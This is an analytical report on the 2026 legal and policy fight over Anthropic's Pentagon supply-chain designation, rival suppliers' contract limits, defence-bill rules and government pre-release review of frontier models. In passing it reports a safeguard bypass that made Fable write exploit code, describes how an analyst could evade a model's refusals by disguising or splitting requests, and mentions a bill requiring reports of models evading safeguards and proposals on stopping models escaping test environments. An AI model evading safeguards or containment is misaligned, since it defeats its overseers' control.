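But the rest of his reading depends on the catch-all phrase "otherwise manipulate". Courts usually interpret such a phrase in line with the examples before it, here sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. If every change a supplier makes to its product counts as manipulation, every company that trains a model is manipulating it, so a court needs some way to separate dangerous changes from ordinary ones. Henderson used hostile intent. A court could also ask whether the supplier would hide the change from its customer. That test would cover a well-meaning company that secretly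 weakened a model, but not one that openly refused a use. The evidence against Anthropic would then be weak, because it had told the Pentagon about its limits repeatedly and in detail.

### A vendor that keeps quiet

Suppose a small company sells the Pentagon a translation model under a contract that forbids using it in interrogations. The Pentagon asks for an "any lawful use" clause. The company declines without giving reasons and never mentions the matter in public. The Pentagon then designates the company a supply-chain risk.

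A company that refused without explaining why would probably lose a retaliation claim in either court. Lin treated Anthropic's private explanations to the Pentagon as protected speech, but a bare refusal expresses hardly any opinion, and the government could easily show that it had reacted to the refusal alone.

If the Pentagon had used section 3252, the company could still win before a judge who agreed with Lin, because openly keeping a contract limit is not sabotage and the right to a hearing doesn't depend on having spoken out. Henderson's reading of section 4713 would also protect the company.

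Under Katsas's reading, a company that has shown it objects to a lawful use and that trains the next version of its model would be vulnerable to designation, because the Pentagon could argue that the company might train the objection into that version. Silence would help a little, because officials would have fewer public statements to cite as grounds for distrust. The company would be safer still if it had sold the Pentagon one finished model and had no part in any later version.

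The Pentagon, though, chooses which statute to use. Section 4713 is the broader of the two, and challenges to its use go to the D.C. Circuit, which has already upheld such a designation. A secretary would therefore have little reason to use section 3252 against an American company again. Lin's interpretation of that law may protect very few vendors unless the full D.C. Circuit adopts a similar one.

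### The outside briefs

Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on April 22. They included former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. On April 23, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon.

TPAF (2026), the foundation of a free-market taxpayers' group, made the best argument on Anthropic's side. It objected that the Pentagon's use of section 4713 had no "intelligible principle", the standard Congress must set for how an official uses a power it grants. If a supply-chain risk is any supplier whose views an official distrusts, the official can apply the law to anyone. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935, so the argument is a better reason to read section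 4713 narrowly than to strike it down.

TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations supported that complaint with practical examples in a parallel brief to Lin. They described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies rebuilding their products to keep their Pentagon work. Their members also feared that the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. CCIA, one of the four associations, concluded in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had left contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

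Thayer gave the strongest version of the government's case in his August response to Lin's ruling. He granted that judges must be able to review national security claims and that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". But he argued that the military must be able to demand more from a supplier whose model its missions depend on. A commander cannot plan around a tool that may be unavailable for some lawful tasks. This is a good reason to exclude Claude from weapons and command systems, but a much weaker one to exclude it from a contractor's payroll work for the Pentagon, and it doesn't support Trump's order to civilian agencies at all.

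### What is lawful now and what could change

As long as Lin's judgment stands, civilian agencies may buy and use Claude. They may also choose another model, provided they are not carrying out Trump's order. Companies that work for the military may use Claude for their other customers, sell computing power to Anthropic and invest in it. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation. She also permanently barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order, because cancelling the designation alone would not have stopped them from cutting Anthropic off again.

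The section 4713 designation is still in force. The Pentagon does not buy Claude for its own systems, and its contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon contracts. Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation, but that makes little difference to this work because the section 4713 designation also covers national security systems. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. The law does not require contractors to do this.

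On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A majority of the court's active judges would have to agree. Morse thinks they probably will, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision as of November 20.

A rehearing would not suspend the designation by itself, and Anthropic might win one without getting Claude back into Pentagon work. In *Hesai*, the judges found that the Pentagon had denied the company a fair process, but they left the company on the list while the Pentagon redid the process. If the full court accepts only Anthropic's complaint about notice, it could also leave the designation in place. Anthropic probably has to win on retaliation or on the meaning of the statute to get the designation cancelled.

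In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction leaves the Ninth Circuit little to decide, because Lin has replaced that injunction with a final judgment. The government had 60 days to appeal the judgment, which would stay in force during an appeal unless a court paused it. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, whose ruling concerned a different statute. It could agree with both Lin and Katsas by holding that Congress required an adversary in section 3252 but not in section 4713.

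## What other AI suppliers agreed to and which restrictions survived, 2026

By the time the courts ruled on Anthropic's designations, eight other companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. All eight accepted some version of the "any lawful use" clause, though at least one kept limits of its own. OpenAI published part of its contract. Reports of Google's terms rely on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon announced the remaining agreements without releasing their text.

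### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to cut Anthropic off. The next day, OpenAI announced three limits in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI also quoted what it called the relevant contract language, but only an extract, so other clauses may qualify it.

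The extract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", then sets limits narrower than the ones OpenAI announced. The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither statute nor Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires a person to approve each strike, so the clause lets OpenAI's model direct a weapon that has passed the Pentagon's senior review.

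The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human decision-maker's approval under the same laws and policies. The extract does not include the ban on developing or using weapons, which OpenAI kept in its general policy in 2024.

OpenAI's best answer is that the contract fixes the rules as they stood in February 2026, so the government cannot loosen the limits by changing its policies. That would matter because Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June. But the extract dates the directive only in the sentence that requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone deploys AI in such weapons. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a government lawyer could argue that this means whatever policy is in force at the time. The extract also doesn't mention senior review, so if a new directive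 abolished that review, OpenAI would have little in the published text to rely on, though it could still insist on the testing.

### The March amendment on surveillance

The first version of the surveillance limit was weak. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under almost any constraint, and otherwise listed laws the Pentagon already had to obey. It allowed domestic law enforcement within the limits of the law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing.

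On March 2, OpenAI announced two new sentences in its agreement with the Pentagon. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

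OpenAI's restriction limits the Pentagon more than existing law does. The Defense Intelligence Agency has searched purchased location data without a warrant, but it could not use OpenAI's models to deliberately track an American that way, even if the search was legal.

But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a large gap. Suppose an analyst buys the location records of a million phones to find one foreign agent, and uses the model to work out where each phone's owner lives and whom they meet. The model would profile many Americans, but the Pentagon could say it was deliberately tracking only the agent. The first sentence also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the government might argue that the limit goes no further than the law. That reading seems weaker, because it would make the words about purchased data almost pointless.

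OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. If this is binding, it may be the most useful part of the amendment, because these agencies are the most likely to analyse data in bulk and OpenAI could refuse to sign a new agreement. But the promise appears in OpenAI's summary, not in the parts of the contract it quoted.

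Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon reportedly collapsed on February 27 because the Pentagon wanted to delete wording about the analysis of data acquired in bulk. Three days later, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's wording on purchased data in the amendment. It may have found a ban on "deliberate" tracking more acceptable than a ban on bulk analysis, or it may have softened its position after the public dispute. The second explanation fits the message Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Anthropic on March 4, which said the two sides were "very close".

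OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI lab and had told the government it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Google's reported terms

The Information made Google's classified agreement public in late April, relying on one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. An unnamed source, possibly the same person, confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

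eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* repeats the wording that The Information reported. The two sides agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not" serve, mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

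If the report is accurate, these limits are weaker than OpenAI's. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses a hope rather than the duty created by "shall not". It is also unclear whether the human oversight wording applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance as long as a person oversaw it. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", which is hard to dispute given the reported wording.

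Google has confirmed that it does classified work but has not published the terms. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson said the company applied its expertise to areas like logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. These are only examples, and the contract, as reported, does not limit the Pentagon to them.

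Hours before the news broke, an open letter signed by more than 560 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal. Staff protests had led to Google's 2018 pledge against weapons, but this time the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, Fortune (2026) reported.

After an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that signs an "any lawful use" clause can still decline to build a weapon, because the clause covers what the Pentagon does with products it has bought and doesn't oblige the supplier to make new ones. But the company can't stop the Pentagon from using its general-purpose model in a weapon.

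### xAI and the May agreements

Elon Musk's xAI, part of the rocket company SpaceX, agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its Grok models in classified systems. Neither side is known to have published the contract.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post, the Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Fortune reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to those of OpenAI and xAI, and that only Anthropic had refused.

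The companies supply different things, which affects what their restrictions can do. The Pentagon gets models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, but mainly computing infrastructure from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026). A cloud company doesn't train the model it hosts for another developer, so its main way to enforce a limit is to cut the customer off, as Microsoft did to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. Reflection, another supplier, makes open-source AI, according to DW. Once a customer has its own copy of an open model, it can retrain the model to remove refusals, and the developer may never find out.

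Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a July 6 letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public almost no details of the contracts. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording it had not offered Anthropic. She also asked whether OpenAI's February 28 terms were still in force, and how xAI's February contract differed from the new ones. The May agreement may therefore have changed the limits OpenAI had published.

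Warren also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept the clause. The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one. The two aims are compatible, since a buyer with eight suppliers can more easily do without a ninth. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post by the commentator thezvi written soon after the February break, called "all lawful use" a "highly unusual" term, but by May it was a normal condition of classified work.

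### Which restrictions survived

Anthropic gave up more than its public stand suggests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection by January 2026, and during the talks it agreed to drop most of its restrictions. It kept only those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

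In the table, "reworded to follow existing law" means the supplier still has a written limit, but the limit adds little or nothing to what law and Pentagon policy already forbid.

| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kept and excluded | Kept and excluded | Dropped: most other restrictions, including the one on offensive cyber operations |
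| OpenAI | Reworded to follow existing law | Kept and still supplying, under the March 2 wording | High-stakes decisions: reworded to follow existing law. Control of its own safety software: kept and still supplying |
| Google (unnamed sources) | Reworded to follow existing law | Reworded to follow existing law | Final say over its safety filters: dropped |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
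| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The entries for OpenAI are based on what it published in February and March. OpenAI is the only supplier known to have kept the Pentagon's business with a surveillance limit that went beyond existing law. That classification is debatable, because OpenAI's wording covers deliberate surveillance, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid mass surveillance whatever its purpose. Google's surveillance entry is also a judgement. Its text mentions mass surveillance, which the law partly allows, but Google has no veto and so no obvious way to stop the Pentagon from doing anything lawful.

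No supplier is known to have kept a contractual ban on autonomous weapons and stayed in business with the Pentagon.

### What a company can check or enforce

OpenAI argued that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's because other labs had relied mainly on usage policies. Judge Lin's findings support that description of Anthropic, which could not see or block the Pentagon's prompts. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost its government business, and before the March amendment.

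OpenAI's amended contract and Anthropic's policy would both forbid, for example, an analyst on a classified network from using the companies' models to match purchased phone records to the names of people who attended a protest in Chicago.

If the ban existed only in the contract, the company would probably never find out about a violation. Similarly, after an American missile strike hit a school in Iran in 2026, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in the attack. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's two limits, which allowed targeting as long as people made the decision.

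Even a company that discovered a breach would have few good options. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract. But Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting roughly that power, to withdraw its model over a disputed use, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the designation gives other suppliers reason to fear the same treatment if they did so.

A model that refuses the request gives some protection even if nobody at the company is watching. OpenAI says it will not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. But a model has only the information the analyst gives it, so the analyst could describe the protesters as foreign suspects, or divide the work into steps that look harmless, such as listing the phones near an address and then finding where each one is at night.

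Safety software that runs around the model is more likely to detect the pattern, because it can compare many requests. OpenAI says it runs and can update this software itself, which lets it check independently whether the Pentagon respects the limits. It does not explain whether an alert would stop a request, or which of its employees could read the alert on a classified network. Google, by contrast, reportedly has to change its filters when officials ask, so they may be able to get a refusal lifted.

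OpenAI also promised to have engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". These staff could understand context that software often misses, and might ask the analyst what the list was for. But they could read only a small sample of the requests. By May, more than 1.3 million employees had used the Pentagon's AI tools and written tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to the press release that Warren quotes. Secrecy rules would also stop OpenAI's staff from telling the public what they saw, and the government decides who holds a clearance.

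Supplying the model only through the cloud would not stop the analyst, because this kind of surveillance normally runs in data centres. OpenAI relies on cloud-only supply mainly to keep its models out of weapons, reasoning that a fully autonomous weapon has to carry the model on board. The rule would exclude a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but not a system in which a model in a data centre chooses targets and sends the coordinates to missiles without a person approving them.

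OpenAI's technical safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic. Michael warned in his March memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but Anthropic could not do this to a model it had already delivered. OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software on a live service, so it seems closer to having that ability, yet the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement within days of Michael's memorandum. Officials could answer that OpenAI had less reason to interfere because it had accepted all lawful uses. On that argument, their objection to Anthropic was mostly about who decides which uses are acceptable, not about a supplier's technical control over its model.

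### Limits in the defence bill

Congress could settle much of this by writing limits into law that would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. The main attempt is in the Senate version of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

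The Senate text would turn the main requirements of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its review process and its call for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also make that phrase more specific:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's independent testing office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
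- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures and near misses.
- AI may not take part in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Sen. Kelly's amendment to the defense bill would require that a person be able to step in, but not that a person approve each strike. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) therefore overstates its effect in reporting that it would effectively override Trump's June order by blocking the removal of people from decisions to kill. Liang also notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The military could therefore still build weapons that Anthropic's limit ruled out.

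But the Senate text would improve on OpenAI's contract because the Pentagon could no longer weaken the basic rules by rewriting its own directive. A contract limit that follows "law, regulation, or Department policy" would therefore be harder to loosen. Investigators would also have the target records as evidence, and no supplier is known to have secured such records by contract. The effect of the testing may depend on funding, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

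Definitions could cause trouble too, because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon (Tan, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

The Senate bill does less about surveillance. Liang found its protections less specific than those in separate proposals from other Democratic senators. Its biggest gap is still purchased data, the issue over which Anthropic's talks reportedly failed. In the House, Valerie Foushee submitted an amendment in June that lists AI surveillance, tracking and profiling inside the United States among the risks it addresses (House Rules Committee, 2026).

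The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version that would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let it decide how to resolve them.

### Oversight of suppliers and the designation power

A separate Senate bill would give the Pentagon more information about its AI suppliers. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in October (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to disclose who can access their model weights and training, and report any case in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

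The bill would not restrict how the Pentagon uses a model, but it might weaken the case for a designation like Anthropic's. If suppliers had to report on their training and safeguards and confirm those reports every 90 days, officials would have a milder way to address the concern that a supplier might secretly alter a future model, and a court could ask why they had not used it.

None of these proposals is reported to narrow section 3252 or section 4713, the two laws Hegseth used to designate Anthropic. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both chambers' bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but also lists new sourcing bans and supply-chain risk frameworks among their reforms. Congress could therefore pass the Senate's limits on autonomous weapons and still leave a defense secretary free to designate a supplier that insisted on stricter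 ones.

### Where the bills stand

A dispute that has little to do with AI has held up the Senate limits. The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. In her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic member, claimed credit for the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use", but she voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion budget and the war with Iran. Mark Kelly, whose proposal supplied part of the AI text, also voted no. On July 14, Democrats blocked the bill in the full Senate over the war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

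By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had got no further than committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still calling for strong limits in the final text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

The November elections did not immediately break the deadlock. On November 17, Tiahrt (2026) was urging Congress, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, to pass the bill without provisions that might harm the AI chip industry. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than six decades, so some version will probably become law. Negotiators from the two chambers would have to choose between the Senate's detailed rules and the House's looser instructions. If they don't finish before this Congress ends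 in early January, the bill and the Banks–Gillibrand proposal will lapse, and the new Congress will have to start again.

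## Government review of new AI models before release, 2026

While Congress argued over the defence bill, the Trump administration began reviewing the most capable AI models before their developers released them. No statute requires developers to take part, and the order that set up the review calls it voluntary. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, and since then developers have had good reason to think they cannot safely refuse a review.

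### How the review began

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's standards agency test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted pre-release review by the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

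By then the White House had become much more interested in such tests. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement brought the company back into talks with the government a few weeks after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company began working with the government on a review process in about late April. Anthropic dealt with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies.

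Some agencies were reportedly already using the model, including the National Security Agency (NSA), even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was removing Claude from its other systems.

On May 21, President Trump refused to sign a first draft of Executive Order 14409 because he feared it would help China catch up, according to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). The draft asked for up to 90 days of early access to new models. The version he signed on June 2 asks for up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

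*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the main decision to the director of the NSA, who uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials select together. Because the partners' early access comes after the government's, the public may wait longer than a month.

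The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing. It also leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the power to require export licences.

### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went to a few partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Kahn (2026) reported in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House about the findings.

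On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it also uses to license chip exports, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). American rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the ban as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

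Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same day. The *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if applied as a general rule. Anthropic later reported that every model in its own tests, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. According to Kahn, many outside security experts also thought the bypass had unlocked nothing new.

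The two sides settled quickly. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

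Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, rather than under an order. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### What is known about the framework

Officials said in early August that they had finished the voluntary framework, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. They discussed it with more than a dozen companies at the White House on August 4. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, leads the work with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the White House had not put one official in charge, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*,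 from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. It exempts American open models, which anyone can download and modify. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might escape it. People familiar with the matter told Ramkumar that developers and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

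In September, a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the text of the review framework, according to Stan (2026) (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*.

Most recently, the White House announced an agreement in early December. AI companies promised to set minimum standards for AI oversight by January 31, 2027, and to hire an outside auditor to check the safety of their models, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

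### What happens to a company that declines

The executive order sets no formal penalty for a company that skips the review. It relies on incentives, has no statutory enforcement power and does not make release depend on approval, as the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. But the Commerce Department can still send another export letter. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised a safety concern afterwards. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom Yicai quotes, thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

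The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, goes further and accuses the administration of punishing companies that don't comply. The June shutdown is weak evidence for that, because the framework did not yet exist and Anthropic had not refused a review. The company says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government and others. Developers may worry more about a shutdown that followed cooperation than about a penalty for declining a review.

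A company that challenged an export letter would have few ways to win, since the 2018 Act bars most court review. It could argue that the letter was a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide within a short, fixed time and that a court must quickly review any ban. Export licensing provides neither safeguard. But no court has settled whether giving the public access to a model is speech, and a judge might well accept a narrow order aimed at hacking.

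### The security case

The government has a good reason to see these models early. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the NSA and the companies that run power grids or banks get such a model before attackers do, they can repair their systems in time. Officials may also know about threats that a developer doesn't. Developers can also miss problems, as Amazon's researchers showed within three days of Fable's release.

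Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to make the review mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

The exemption for open models weakens the security case for review. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Reviewing American models also does little about foreign ones. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the exploit code that led to the shutdown.

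### The review as a lever

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and expects a rival to release a similar one in April. Officials take the full 30 days for their review and then ask for more tests. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is waiting for the company to sign an "any lawful use" clause. The company can see that signing might help its model get through review, even if nobody mentions the two matters together.

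Secrecy would make such pressure hard to prove. A developer waiting for the NSA cannot show that it has met a classified threshold, and the executive order gives it no right it could enforce in court. By contrast, a company whose merger the FCC delays can point to a published legal test, and Skydance's promises appeared in the FCC's order. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government could keep its tests secret and still publish a rough measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the review covers them.

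Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Kahn's readers much the same in June. He said the requirements keep changing, stay secret, and in practice fall hardest on companies the administration dislikes. Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request, which seems to support his view. But timing explains at least part of that difference, because Fable was already public when officials learned of the bypass, whereas they could still ask OpenAI to wait.

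In late June, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable's return, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic had particular reason to worry, because the Pentagon had called it a security threat and now had a say in whether the public could use its best model.

### Whether approval has depended on use restrictions

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that officials required a developer to drop a use restriction as a condition of releasing a model, though there is good evidence that they asked for tighter restrictions.

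| Case | What officials asked for | Effect on the developer's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Safeguards that users could not bypass | Tighter: a new filter that also blocks some harmless requests |
| Mythos, 2026 | Fewer users who raised security concerns | Tighter: Anthropic revoked some access |
| GPT-5.6, June to July 2026 | A limited first release | Fewer users for about two weeks; no known change in permitted uses |
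| Voluntary framework, from August 2026 | Early access to the strongest closed models | Unknown |

Officials first told WIRED that Fable could return only if nobody could get around its guardrails, which security experts said was impossible. The Washington Post reported that the White House had objected to 50 existing users of Anthropic's restricted model and 111 that the company planned to add. Both reports appear in Ground News' *Claude Explains Why "Claude Fable 5 Is Currently Unavailable"*, a collection of news summaries. The Pentagon had penalised Anthropic in February for keeping limits on surveillance and weapons, but the Commerce Department penalised it in June because a limit on hacking was too easy to evade.

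Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*: to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for current and future releases. The third is vague enough that officials could later use it to bring up a usage policy, though nobody has reported that they did. An earlier letter used similar words "without elaborating", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

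The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content or give one political party early access to a model before an election. It offers no example of either, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

### What Mythos did for Anthropic's bargaining power

Several agencies wanted Mythos, so officials were willing to listen to Anthropic. Lutnick and Bessent helped calm the dispute, according to Axios, and an administration source praised the company's cooperation. Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In return, it offered early access to new models, staff to help government testers, computing power for their research and faster warnings about misuse. Much of this extended work it was already doing.

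But Mythos did not get Claude back into the Pentagon's contracts. The Treasury and the Commerce Department could value the model for cyber defence, but they had no power over Defense Secretary Hegseth's designation. The ability that made Mythos attractive also gave the government a reason to control it. Anthropic also could not expect to stay ahead for long, since OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its approved partners on the day the government let Mythos return. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

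### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could write federal oversight of these models into law. The main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has support from both parties. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on August 24 Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, was pressing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted the bill to cover containment, the measures that stop a model from escaping its test environment. Like the defence bill, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

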